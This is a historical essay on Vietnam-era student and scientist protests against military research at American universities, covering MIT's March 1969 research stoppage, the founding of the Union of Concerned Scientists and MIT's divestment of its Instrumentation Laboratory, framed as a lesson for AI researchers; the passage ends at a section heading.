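# Campus protests against weapons research in the Vietnam era, and what they show about redirecting AI research

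## How much weapons research did American universities do, and who objected?

Between about 1966 and 1975, students and scientists at American universities tried to stop military research at their institutions. The United States was fighting in Vietnam, and the Department of Defense (DoD) paid for much of the physics and engineering on the larger campuses. Protesters picketed administrators, occupied a laboratory at Stanford and called a one-day halt to research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Over the same years, MIT and Stanford each gave up a large research organisation with military contracts, Congress limited what DoD could fund, and DoD's spending on universities fell steeply. The war, the federal budget and the mood in Congress were also changing, so it takes care to tell what the protesters caused. The answer matters again now that researchers in artificial intelligence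 (AI) sign petitions and resign over what their employers build.

### How the military came to pay for university science

Before the Second World War the federal government paid for very little university research. *The Endless Frontier* (Stephan, 2015) cites an estimate that universities and medical schools spent $31 million on research in 1940, nearly all of it from endowments, foundations and donors. The estimate came from Vannevar Bush, a former MIT vice-president who ran the government's wartime research office and contracted universities to work on weapons. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, employed thousands of people and spent more than a billion dollars. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) reports that MIT's research contracts brought in over 34 times as much in 1944–45 as they had five years earlier.

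Bush closed his office when the war ended. He had proposed a civilian agency to fund basic research, meaning research with no immediate practical use, but political disputes delayed that agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), until 1952. The armed services filled the gap. In 1946 the new Office of Naval Research received authority to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research" (Science for the People, *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, 1981). *William A. Bardeen* (2026), the biography of a physicist whose father held Navy contracts, suggests that the atomic bomb project had convinced the services to keep up their ties with scientists, even when the science was of no immediate use to them. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) ranks DoD among the largest funders of university research from 1945 to 1970, and as the most important one in the physical sciences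 and engineering.

### Grants, contracts and overhead

Universities received federal money through grants, which supported research that professors proposed, and contracts, which bought research that the sponsor wanted. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, counted 625 federal grants, worth $28 million, and 315 federal contracts at one university for fiscal 1968. But the military services also used contracts to support professors who chose their own problems, so a DoD contract did not necessarily mean that the military had chosen the research.

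Much larger contracts went to special laboratories, which universities managed but staffed mainly with non-faculty employees. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, employed about 1,900 people in 1968. Everyone on its payroll, including students, needed a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. Weapons-related research was not always secret. In 1966 another MIT laboratory held $300,000 in defence contracts for work relevant to missile re-entry and space exploration, all of it unclassified.

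On top of salaries and materials, sponsors paid overhead, which went towards costs shared across projects, such as buildings and administration. AAU, the association of leading research universities, says these payments now also cover laboratory operations, compliance and data storage. In 1967 the Instrumentation Laboratory spent nearly $19 million on wages and $10.4 million on overhead. MIT's comptroller, Paul Cusick, warned in 1969 that losing the special laboratories could leave the institute with an extra $12 million in overhead costs. A university president who closed a weapons laboratory therefore faced a shortfall in the budgets of departments that had nothing to do with weapons.

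### The scale of the work

In fiscal 1969 federal agencies committed $1,475 million to research and development at universities, and DoD supplied $279 million of it, or 19 per cent. The figures come from *Federal obligations for science and engineering to universities and colleges*, a table from NCSES, the government's science statistics centre. DoD's share had been 26 per cent in 1963. By 1969 the federal health department funded more than twice as much university research as DoD, and NSF's share was 13 per cent.

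The 19 per cent is a poor measure of weapons research because it includes work that had little to do with weapons and omits some laboratories that universities ran for the government. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970) describes a Navy project on preventing tooth decay that had run for 14 years, and Army support for mathematical theory with no direct relevance to the Army's needs. The figure leaves out the $140 million that went in fiscal 1970 to federal research centres that universities managed for DoD, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It also leaves out the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, which the University of California ran with funding from the Atomic Energy Commission.

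The money was also spread very unevenly. MIT ranked first among the country's non-industrial defence contractors during the war, and in 1967 DoD still paid for more than a third of the research on its campus. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) reports that Stanford ranked fourth among universities in 1969, with $16.4 million in military contracts. MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory spent about $53 million in 1967, more than half of it from DoD, so that one laboratory received more military money than all of Stanford. Stanford also owned the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that did another $28.7 million in military work. Princeton did very little weapons research, though its students and faculty argued about it at length.

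### Who objected

Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main national organisation of the student left, had chapters at MIT and Stanford and opposed university weapons research as part of its broader opposition to American power. Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, later renamed Science for the People, organised within the profession. Its members confronted colleagues who advised the Pentagon, especially members of Jason, an invitation-only group of mostly academic physicists who worked on military problems during the summer.

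At MIT, a few young physicists formed the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC) to organise the research stoppage of 4 March 1969. The professors who had joined them found the students' language alienating, and the students thought the professors timid. The professors split off to form the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which still exists. Stanford's April 3rd Movement took its name from a mass meeting on that date in 1969, where the campus's antiwar factions united against classified research and SRI's work on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency.

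Older scientists had been uneasy for longer. By the late 1960s, the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, opposed university weapons contracts except in a national emergency.

### Four different aims

People in these groups wanted four things, and a result that satisfied one of them could be a defeat for another.

Many protesters aimed to end the war, and closing a laboratory was a means to that end, perhaps a weak one. In a 1967 pamphlet, the MIT chapter of SDS conceded that MIT "does not directly service the war in Vietnam" but blamed it for producing the technology that made such a war possible.

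Others objected to secrecy on campus. The faculty and students who picketed Stanford's offices in May 1966 called secret contracts a violation of academic freedom and integrity. A ban on classified research would fully address that complaint, even if the same engineers continued the work a mile away. It would still allow unclassified military research on campus.

Some protesters had the narrower aim of stopping particular weapons, usually chemical weapons, the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and MIRV, a technique for sending several warheads from one missile to separate targets. They needed the weapon to be cancelled, regardless of which institution was designing it.

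The protesters' most ambitious aim was a say over what science was done. SACC wanted MIT's special laboratories to keep their staff and move to civilian work, a change known as conversion. At Stanford, a radical minority on an official committee wanted the university to take control of SRI for the same purpose. SACC wrote in a flyer, "The question is one of power as well as reason." It was less clear who should hold that power. Jonathan Kabat, a biology student in SACC, told an MIT review panel that the group was not asking for student power. He asked what would happen if the student body voted to build a gas chamber, and he trusted instead in the conscience of individual scientists.

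The debate over the ABM shows how sharply these aims could conflict. Frank Press, an earth scientist on the same panel, pointed out that the Senate was seriously challenging the Pentagon on a major strategic weapon for the first time. The laboratories' technical knowledge had helped make that challenge possible. Someone who mainly wanted to stop the ABM therefore had a reason to keep Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, even though an opponent of campus secrecy had good reason to want it gone.

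### The case for military research on campus

Defenders of the work appealed to academic freedom. At Stanford, the former provost Frederick Terman and William Rambo, who ran the electronics laboratories, argued in 1966 that this freedom includes a professor's right to take on secret research. Terman added that Harvard, which publicly banned such research, let its faculty do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. A Stanford faculty committee largely agreed the following year, and called any limit on students' participation "a most objectionable form of paternalism". The linguist Noam Chomsky, who sat on the MIT panel, objected that if a laboratory admits only people with clearances, accepting the government's decisions on national security becomes a condition of working there. Terman's argument protects a researcher's choice of subject, but secrecy prevents colleagues without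 clearances from reading or checking the results.

William McMillan, a chemist who had been science adviser to the American commander in Vietnam, made the most forthright case for weapons research on grounds of national defence. Speaking at MIT on 4 March 1969, he said that academics had contributed almost nothing to the war, and that hundreds of small improvements, in mine detection for instance, could shorten it and reduce casualties. He asked whether his audience was prepared to give up the means of defending the country. His argument depends largely on whether universities were needed for this work. Roger Woodbury, the Instrumentation Laboratory's deputy director, estimated that private industry might have taken another two decades to match the laboratory's advances in inertial guidance, which steers using onboard instruments alone. Yet the panel also heard that if MIT dropped its work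 on the Navy's Poseidon missile, MIRV research would simply continue at Raytheon and General Electric, at a higher cost. Both claims can be true, because refusing to do research can slow a technology while few people know how to build it, but does much less once companies have the design.

Some people inside the laboratories argued that they could restrain the military because they worked for it. Joel Resnick of Lincoln Laboratory said his colleagues had reviewed Sentinel, a proposed ABM system, for DoD and the president's science advisers, and that after their briefings officials generally realised it would not be effective. Edwin Porter of the Instrumentation Laboratory warned that if MIT withdrew it would have "little or no chance to influence" the defence effort. Kabat replied that research into a weapon feeds the arms race whatever the researchers conclude, and Chomsky thought the ABM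 dangerous whether or not it worked. The Sentinel review is still the best evidence for the insiders' case, though it rests on the account of Resnick, who was defending his own laboratory.

The remaining argument was that DoD funded basic science generously. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) describes a Princeton group that tested theories of gravity with Army and Navy money. The group often pursued new ideas without first having to justify them to its sponsors, and reported the results afterwards. George Gamota, a DoD research director, later counted 20 North Americans who had won Nobel prizes for work the department supported.

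Critics answered that the military could still influence a field even if researchers chose freely within their projects. In 1969 and 1970 graduate students at Stanford collected about a hundred DoD contracts and compared the professors' descriptions of the work with the contract monitors' descriptions. The professors, Leslie reports, described wide-ranging questions of basic science, while their sponsors listed a smaller number of military uses. The Army's chief scientist told the students that whether research counted as basic depended on who was looking at it. Both descriptions could have been true, since a physicist may be free to pick any problem while DoD decides which kinds of physicist get laboratories and students.

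### From 1966 to 1975

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1966 | Stanford's administrators admit that a campus laboratory has run a CIA-sponsored study for eight years; fifty people picket |
| April 1967 | SDS marches on SRI's headquarters |
| March 1969 | SACC and UCS hold the research stoppage at MIT |
| April 1969 | Students occupy a Stanford laboratory for nine days; Stanford's academic senate effectively bans classified research; MIT agrees to review its special laboratories |
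| May 1969 | Stanford's trustees vote to give up SRI |
| Late 1969 | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment, which limits DoD research money to projects with a "direct and apparent" military purpose |
| 1970 | American troops enter Cambodia and campus protests turn violent; Congress loosens the amendment's wording |
| 1973 | MIT completes its separation from the Instrumentation Laboratory; the last American combat troops leave Vietnam |
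| 1975 | The war ends; DoD now supplies 8 per cent of federal research money at universities |

Changes in research over these years can be followed through laboratory funding, research subjects and scientists' careers, which could change independently. A laboratory could leave its university and keep its contracts, as SRI did. A physicist who lost a Navy contract could continue the same experiments on an NSF grant. Careers could also change in ways that nobody had campaigned for. Gross and colleagues find that young scientists with DoD funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many of them went to industry.

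## What did the research stoppage of March 1969 achieve?

The Science Action Coordinating Committee and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) asked scientists and engineers at MIT to stop their research on 4 March 1969 and spend the day discussing how the government used science. There is no good evidence that the stoppage changed what any laboratory worked on. But UCS grew out of it and went on to challenge the government over missile defence and nuclear power.

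### From strike to stoppage

The idea for the stoppage came up over dinner in the autumn of 1968, when three physics graduate students, Joel Feigenbaum, Alan Chodos and Ira Rubenzahl, wondered what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the Vietnam War ended. Chodos recalled in Inside Higher Ed (2019) that only Rubenzahl was an MIT student. The other two were visiting from Cornell because their adviser, Kurt Gottfried, was on sabbatical at MIT.

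*March 4* (Allen, 1970) contains the talks, almost exactly as given, and a history of the planning by Murray Eden, an engineering professor who helped to organise the day. Eden wrote that the students had already shortened the planned stoppage to one day when they took a draft statement to Gottfried on 20 November. But Chodos remembered wanting a real strike, which the professors' statement turned into a one-day stoppage.

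The word "strike" caused trouble in January, when the journal *Science* used it in a headline before the organisers had announced anything inside MIT. Three professors hurriedly wrote to the journal to say they were planning a day of discussion. Eden explains that many scientists regarded research as a way of life and guarded their time for it, so they saw the stoppage as a personal sacrifice. A strike also implied a dispute with an employer, and the organisers had to assure MIT's president, Howard Johnson, that they had no quarrel with the institute. Other colleagues thought it improper for a scientist to stop work, or feared that a canvass would divide the faculty over something unrelated to teaching.

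The students and professors on the planning committee were already quarrelling. SACC had written an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, urging him to seek closer university ties with the departments of health, housing and transport instead of DoD. The professors refused to let the committee sign it on everyone's behalf. In December the faculty signatories had turned down Feigenbaum's suggestion to form their own organisation, but they changed their minds after the press reports. SACC and UCS would each run their own sessions, and Eden says the two groups worked together easily from then on.

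In February, colleagues who disliked the stoppage proposed an official MIT convocation instead. The day would have been a holiday, so nobody would have had to decide whether to stop work. The professors negotiated over several meetings without consulting the students. They then gave up, partly because a neutral programme would have removed the element of protest and probably led SACC to hold a rival meeting.

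### The proposals and the turnout

Forty-eight MIT professors sponsored the faculty statement, including Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot ELIZA. They proposed to:

- keep government policy on science and technology under continual examination
- find ways to turn applied research from military technology towards environmental and social problems
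- ask students to think about these issues before helping to build destructive weapons
- oppose the ABM system, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons
- explore how scientists and engineers could organise for political action.

The statement made no demands about MIT's own laboratories, but SACC did in the proposals that Rubenzahl presented on the day. SACC wanted MIT to convert the special laboratories, stop giving academic credit for classified work, abolish its officer training programme, and help students and staff find civilian jobs. It also wanted DoD to stop funding basic research.

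Nobody knows how many people stopped work. The professors decided not to send out a reply card because they did not want colleagues to feel they had to choose sides, and some supporters telephoned to complain that they could not add their names. MIT's main auditorium, which seats about 1,200, was full. Feigenbaum said that between 250 and 300 students had worked on exhibits, posters and poetry for the occasion. Eden reports that other universities planned similar actions after the *Science* article, and SACC's Jonathan Kabat described a national movement, but neither said how many campuses were involved.

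The turnout among working scientists disappointed some of those present. One speaker from the floor noticed "a conspicuous absence of the Cambridge scientific community". That morning he had asked a Harvard class on automata theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, to discuss the issues. Somebody replied that computing machines had not done much harm to many people, and the class was happy to end the discussion. Eric Mann, a member of SDS, said that employees at Lincoln Laboratory had told organisers they were afraid even to circulate a leaflet.

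### What the speakers disagreed about

The speakers mainly disagreed about whether scientists could do more by working with the government or by opposing it. Victor Weisskopf, who headed MIT's physics department, thought that both were necessary but that no one person could do both. In his view, insiders prepared officials to accept the protesters' arguments, and protesters made the insiders look moderate. He expected the two groups to distrust each other, and he saw a risk that insiders would come to enjoy power and that outsiders would fall for slogans. His only firm limit was that nobody should build weapons merely because the technical problem was interesting.

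Mann thought working from within mostly served the employer. He said people told themselves they would speak out once they reached a senior position, but very few ever did. He wanted small groups of scientists, teachers and technicians to speak openly at work, support one another financially and expect to lose their jobs. He thought expelling the military from campus would make people see it as a political force instead of a public service, though he did not claim that this would hamper the military.

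Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and bargaining, warned against turning every issue into a moral crusade. He argued that this makes it hard to compromise or to decide which issues matter most, and that opponents cannot concede a point without admitting that they are bad people. Someone who considered the ABM idiotic could resign and denounce it for the next fifteen years, but might have more influence by staying close to the technology and the arguments inside government. This advice assumes that officials will listen, but Weisskopf, who also favoured advising the government, admitted that it had rarely taken rational advice on military matters in recent years.

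L. W. Gruenberg, a physical scientist who spoke about government weapons laboratories, argued that a refusal to work on something carries more weight from an insider, whom the government has a stake in keeping, than from a lifelong protester, who has no labour to withdraw. A questioner asked why insiders who had built the hydrogen bomb and the missiles should be expected to behave differently in future, and Gruenberg admitted he had no simple answer.

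McMillan, the former adviser to the American command in Vietnam, complained instead that militant academics would not trust officials to decide about the ABM but would not study enough to become experts themselves.

### Did any laboratory change its work?

The best example of conversion described at the event had begun about three years earlier. Ronald Probstein explained how MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, which had worked on missile re-entry entirely with defence money, had moved into air pollution, water pollution, medical research and desalination. Its professors included a former designer of atomic bombs and specialists in ballistic missiles. None had worked in the new fields, but much of their knowledge carried over. For example, a model of how hot gases flow helped with separating ice from salt water.

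By 1969 the laboratory's budget had doubled to about $600,000, and 65 per cent of it went to what Probstein called socially oriented research. The main difficulty was finding sponsors. The Interior Department and the oil companies turned down a two-year proposal, at $150,000 a year, to study how to contain oil slicks. The car industry and the Public Health Service would not pay for a $350,000 study of why engines pollute. The conversion was also partial. Probstein had never intended to cut ties with DoD, and the Navy paid for some of the new work. An audience member asked how many Vietnamese children had died because of the remaining 35 per cent. Still, the laboratory had changed direction without any protest, because a handful of professors decided to and found sponsors.

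SACC's proposals might not have affected this laboratory even when it worked on missiles. When asked what counted as war research, Rubenzahl said anything classified, and the laboratory's re-entry work was unclassified.

MIT eventually gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory, but *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review of Allen's book in Bunk, rejects the idea that the March talks were the cause. According to the review, the administration seriously considered moving the laboratory off campus only after students began trying to storm the building later that spring. M. C. Grignetti, who also spoke on conversion, suggested lobbying Congress to remove research unrelated to defence from DoD's budget and to create a civilian agency to fund it. Congress restricted DoD's research spending later that year through the Mansfield Amendment, but the resemblance to Grignetti's proposal alone does not show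 that the talks had any influence.

### What UCS did next

Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Cornell, gave the talk that most resembled UCS's later work. He told the audience that most of them opposed the ABM and that he was there to tell them why, which Chodos thought accurate but somewhat demeaning. Bethe explained that the system's long-range interceptor, Spartan, had to hit incoming warheads above the atmosphere. An attacker could release balloons there that looked exactly like warheads on radar. Air resistance would separate the balloons from the warheads during re-entry, but too late for Spartan to intercept them.

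Nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere would also tear electrons from atoms, and the electrons would block the defenders' radar. Spartan's own warheads could cause this blackout, which could last about ten minutes, roughly the time between a missile's detection and its impact. Bethe worried most that the other side would respond to a strong defence by building more missiles.

In *Beyond March 4*, a statement handed out on the day, Gottfried (1969) argued that secrecy and technical complexity had left voters and Congress unable to scrutinise some of the government's gravest decisions, so they needed this kind of analysis from scientists outside government. He assumed that the existing political system could adapt. Many of the students were less hopeful, and Feigenbaum told the audience that intellectuals should question the distribution of wealth as well as the war.

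The organisation first worked on the ABM and investigated how Massachusetts officials handled air pollution, meat inspection and pesticides. According to EBSCO's encyclopaedia article *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded*, two members, Henry Kendall and Dan Ford, used the Freedom of Information Act in the mid-1970s to obtain Atomic Energy Commission documents showing that the commission had covered up technical failures in the nuclear industry. Reporters followed up, and regulation became stricter. The article also credits UCS with the closure of the Yankee Rowe and Trojan reactors in 1992 and 1993. UCS's role in the closures is harder to establish, because the owners of an ageing reactor also have to consider the cost of repairs.

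In the 1980s UCS returned to missile defence and opposed President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles partly from space. The government cut the programme back to a small research effort, and both sides claimed victory. Later governments revived the programme.

A one-day event could not have done this work. The ABM debate lasted for months, and getting documents out of a government agency and explaining them to reporters took people who could work on it over time. By 2009, according to Physics Today's *In profile*, UCS had a staff of 130 and a budget of almost $20 million. Its growth brought criticism that it did not speak for science. Only about a fifth of its members were physical scientists, and John Marburger, President George W. Bush's science adviser, accused it of oversimplifying complex issues. Kendall answered that UCS was open about its supporters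 and circulated its statements among scientists for support.

UCS gave much less attention to the faculty statement's second proposal, to redirect research. It mostly judged technologies that others had developed. This work could affect research if it led the government to cancel a programme, but it did not give scientists more say over what their own laboratories did.

### Did the professors weaken the protest?

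Allen's reviewer accuses the professors of weakening the strike by persuading the administration to endorse a day of reflection. In this view, the talks were the most palatable protest the faculty could devise. Eden disputes part of this, saying that the negotiations over an official convocation failed. But he was one of the organisers, and he concedes that the students gave up some of their political aims by bringing in professors.

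A longer strike would probably not have done much more against the war. Eden points out that the industries supplying the war would have carried on, at least in the short run, even if all basic research had stopped. The students wanted professors involved partly because they could attract famous speakers and publicity.

The professors mattered even more afterwards. SACC lasted only a few more months, because its members graduated and moved away. Chodos himself went back to Cornell, having made almost no progress on his thesis that year. Kendall and Gottfried, who had established careers, kept UCS going. Chodos had expected SACC to carry on and UCS to wither as its members returned to their laboratories. UCS's survival suited MIT's provost, Jerome Wiesner, who had written to the organisers in December that a continuing contribution to arms control would be worth more than a day's stoppage.

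UCS's success is good evidence against the charge that faculty sponsorship achieved nothing, but it is a weaker answer to students who were mainly concerned about the missile work at MIT, because UCS chose to work on other things.

### The radicals and the American Physical Society

Other scientists had started organising before the stoppage. In 1967 Charles Schwartz, a physicist at Berkeley, sent the magazine *Physics Today* a letter urging physicists to oppose the war. The editors rejected it, saying it was not about physics. Schwartz then proposed that one per cent of the members of the American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, should be able to call a vote on any issue of concern to the society.

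Opponents argued that physicists had no special competence in politics and that controversy could endanger their federal funding. In a Physics Today editorial, *What We Are Not Against*, R. Hobart Ellis added that physicists should not use the prestige of their discoveries to win arguments on unrelated subjects. Supporters replied that physicists did know about weapons, and that a small group was already advising the government in secret as though it spoke for all physicists.

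The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes, and in 1968 it lost by three to one. The APS Council had enclosed its objections with the ballot papers, and one member complained of "electioneering at the polls", but the Council's letter probably does not explain such a wide margin.

After this defeat, Schwartz, Martin Perl of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and others founded the group that became Science for the People. About 300 physicists crowded into its first meeting, at the APS conference of January 1969, and discussed the coming stoppage. Fox, one of the group's Boston organisers, says in *History of SESPA* (1970) that the 4 March stoppage stimulated the movement. Contacts made for the event led to a group of industrial scientists in Boston who handed out leaflets at shopping centres.

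By 1970 Science for the People had groups in ten cities, with no officers and only voluntary dues. Members circulated a pledge to refuse war research and helped farm workers learn about the dangers of pesticides. Kelly Moore, a sociologist quoted in Bunk's *Why a Radical 1970s Science Group Is More Relevant Than Ever*, distinguishes them from earlier scientists who simply declined to make weapons. Science for the People also asked how capitalism and racism shaped research.

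More than 2,000 people attended a debate on the ABM at the APS meeting in April 1969. About 250 physicists marched to the White House, and delegations visited the offices of more than 60 senators. Fox reports that respondents to a poll at the meeting opposed the system by four to one. They may not have been typical of APS members, but the result suggests that many physicists opposed the ABM without wanting their society to campaign on political questions.

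Robert March of the University of Wisconsin tried again in 1971, with an amendment that would have committed APS to improve the quality of life and avoid activities "judged to contribute harmfully" to human welfare. Many otherwise sympathetic members asked who would do the judging. The amendment failed by 4,388 votes to 3,579, with 45 per cent in favour.

Members of the American Physical Society overwhelmingly approved a Forum on Physics and Society, which began work in January 1972 and organised debates at the society's meetings. Casper, who chaired the Forum when he wrote *Physicists and public policy*, stresses in that paper that it did not grow out of Schwartz's campaign and represented a much wider range of opinion. Its organisers struggled to find speakers to defend government policy, and in 1973 nobody from the Department of Defense or its advisory committees would come to defend official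 secrecy.

The Forum also persuaded APS to spend up to $35,000 to send two physicists to work in Congress for a year. One worked on legislation about the petroleum shortage, and the other helped to set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice. In 1975 APS created a Panel on Public Affairs, which later commissioned expert studies of reactor safety and directed-energy weapons. The APS Council eventually did issue a public statement supporting nuclear arms control, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, attacked the society for it.

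## Why did MIT give up its missile laboratory instead of converting it?

In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, a year after a review panel had advised it to keep the laboratory and move it gradually towards civilian work. MIT had barred the laboratory from new weapons development but could not find civilian sponsors to replace the Department of Defense, and its leaders did not want the laboratory to decline. Lincoln Laboratory, which depended even more heavily on military money, stayed with MIT.

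### Most of MIT's research money

MIT's two special laboratories accounted for almost 70 per cent of the $176 million it spent on research in fiscal 1969, according to Time's autumn 1969 article *Universities*. MIT received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, and only $17 million of it paid for work on the campus. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance system for the Navy's Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads to separate targets. Lincoln Laboratory, in the suburb of Lexington, worked mainly on radar, satellite communications and missile defence, and got 98 per cent of its funds from the Pentagon.

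MIT had worried about these laboratories long before the Vietnam War. *In the Public Interest*, a faculty report on secrecy in research (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), records that MIT discussed changing or cutting its ties with the laboratories in 1956 and again in 1963, and did nothing either time. In 1965 a visiting committee warned MIT against "unwarranted growth" in both laboratories.

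After the March stoppage, SACC demanded that the Instrumentation Laboratory end its work on Poseidon and on Army helicopters. Radical students marched on the building in April. Later that month MIT's president, Howard Johnson, agreed to have a panel review both laboratories and put William Pounds, dean of the management school, in charge. The panel eventually had 22 members, including laboratory managers, engineering professors, SACC's Jonathan Kabat and the physicist Victor Weisskopf. Noam Chomsky, who was lecturing at Oxford that term, flew in every week.

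### What the panel heard

One dispute was about whether the laboratories had anything to do with Vietnam. Charles Broxmeyer, a guidance engineer at the Instrumentation Laboratory, told the panel that "every shred of evidence" showed they did not. Bridger found contrary evidence in the transcripts. Under questioning, Lincoln's director, Milton Clauser, acknowledged that his staff had worked on radar to detect moving people after a personal appeal from a Pentagon official. The military had sent one radar unit to guard an American camp in Vietnam, and Lincoln was also developing an antenna to find tunnels.

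Lincoln's staff also played down the secrecy of their work, saying that most of the classified material they held was background documents from the government. But MIT's public relations office reported that 40 per cent of the laboratory's research was classified, so the protesters were right on this point as well.

Most of the people who wrote to the panel defended the laboratories. Bridger counted 173 letters and 254 petition signatures supporting them, and 25 letters and a little over a hundred signatures opposing them. The 236 Instrumentation Laboratory employees who signed a petition for the Poseidon programme had jobs at stake, so the count is a good guide to the mood of the staff whose work MIT would have had to convert, but not to campus opinion. A union representing 860 laboratory workers threatened to go to court if MIT cut back their research.

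Some employees objected on principle. Thomas Casey argued that missile designers were no better qualified than other citizens to decide how the country used missiles. He thought an engineer who refused to build a missile that the government considered necessary was trying to dictate policy. Broxmeyer accused the professors of scapegoating. He thought they felt guilty about Hiroshima and helpless about Vietnam, and wanted to purify themselves by destroying other people's work.

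Paul Easton, a physicist who had recently left Lincoln, said his colleagues did not believe the ABM system would work but stayed because they were loyal to their team. He said this loyalty extended up the chain of command, which made it uncomfortable to resent the Defense Department. Easton was only one witness, and Pounds cut his testimony short, but the panel heard from very few ordinary researchers.

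The panel paid more attention to former presidential advisers. Jerome Wiesner, MIT's provost, thought the institute could study the technology behind weapons but should try not to develop "things that kill people". George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had resigned from his Pentagon posts over Vietnam, said that dismantling the Instrumentation Laboratory would not stop the arms race and would probably make the Poseidon missile's guidance somewhat worse.

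### The panel's compromise

The panel issued a first report at the end of May 1969 and a final one in October. According to Chan and colleagues, the panel wanted the laboratories to take on more civilian projects, work more closely with students and reduce the barriers of secrecy, with a standing committee overseeing them. It did not ask them to give up military research. It held, much as Wiesner did, that MIT should not build prototypes of weapons "except in times of grave national emergency".

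All the members agreed that Poseidon had crossed this line. Time reported that they split over the laboratory's research on vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought such aircraft were a long way from production and could one day carry passengers between cities. Chomsky expected the military to use them mainly to put down uprisings in countries under American influence. The exception for emergencies was also doubtful, since a grave emergency might leave no time to develop a prototype.

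The majority said it was making no collective judgement on military strategy. Chomsky called such judgements inescapable, since MIT had already made one by accepting the contracts. In *A Report from the Front*, Brooks (1973) later asked whether developing multiple warheads implied that a university endorsed their deployment. If so, MIT had been taking sides for years. Otherwise, the panel had little reason to single out Poseidon except that work so close to production did not belong in a university. The panel relied on this objection to where the work was done, and moving the laboratory out of MIT would answer it completely.

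The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the Poseidon missile itself and wanted work on it to stop as soon as possible. It argued that successful flight tests of multiple warheads would be "irreversible" because they would make arms control much harder. An inspector can count missiles from a distance but cannot see how many warheads each one carries.

### From trial to divestment

In September 1969 the executive committee of MIT's governing board announced that the institute would take on no new obligations to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". Existing contracts could continue, and the board said MIT might still advance technology "in areas that have defense applications". The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* later overstated the policy by calling it a ban on military research.

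The faculty voted 450 to 11 in October to try out the panel's recommendations. Johnson told the same meeting that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* reports that he also warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it could not find money for civilian work. So divestment, in which the university gives up the laboratory and the work continues elsewhere, was already the fallback when the trial began.

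A standing committee of ten, including two students and two laboratory employees, began reviewing proposed contracts in private. Some laboratory staff reportedly called it the "morals committee". SACC complained that it was secretive and had too few students.

MIT also renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and replaced him as director. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* reported a retirement, but Draper told reporters that MIT had fired him. The columnist Joseph Alsop called his removal "Oppenheimer in reverse", after the physicist whom the government had stripped of his security clearance in 1954. Draper opposed conversion for practical reasons. He said he did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" He expected researchers to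 leave for better-paid work if civilian money ran short.

His successor, Charles Miller, was a civil engineer who had pioneered the use of computers to study cities. Before Miller took over, the November Action Coalition, an alliance of Boston radical groups, published a private memorandum he had written to Johnson. Miller wrote that the Urban Systems Laboratory, MIT's main centre for civilian research, was $500,000 short. Johnson was about to announce a $1 million Ford Foundation grant for converting the special laboratories, and Miller feared that this would look like a concession to radicals and give a "misleading illusion" of conversion.

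The coalition said the memorandum proved that conversion was a fraud. In *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, a Harvard Crimson report, Sternhell quoted Miller denying this and saying there was more than one way to reach the goal. The memorandum partly supports the protesters, because the new director plainly doubted that the grant would convert anything. But he was arguing about where to spend a scarce million dollars, and MIT had never officially promised to convert the whole laboratory. The coalition was not always accurate either. Its spokesmen said the document had come anonymously in the post, but one of its leaders later admitted that someone had taken it from Johnson's office.

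In November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to the Instrumentation Laboratory for three hours, until several hundred police, some with shotguns and dogs, dispersed them. The protesters' tactics had little support on campus. The faculty had given Johnson a standing ovation when he promised to call the police if there was violence, and the undergraduate senate had backed him. But the months of conflict changed some people's minds. George Katsiaficas, an undergraduate on the Pounds panel, had at first supported MIT's war-related research, with a review panel to keep it in check. He became a radical, and police arrested him during the protests.

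Faculty opinion moved towards divestment over the winter, as threats and rumours of violence continued and the standing committee deadlocked. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro also came out for divestment. He worked in the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, MIT's best example of conversion. He argued that national budgets decided what universities worked on, and that converting the special laboratories would only make more people compete for the same scarce civilian money.

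Johnson announced the decision on 20 May. He said MIT had no right to go on damaging the laboratory with "a restriction that neither the laboratory nor its contractors are willing to accept".

### Why conversion failed

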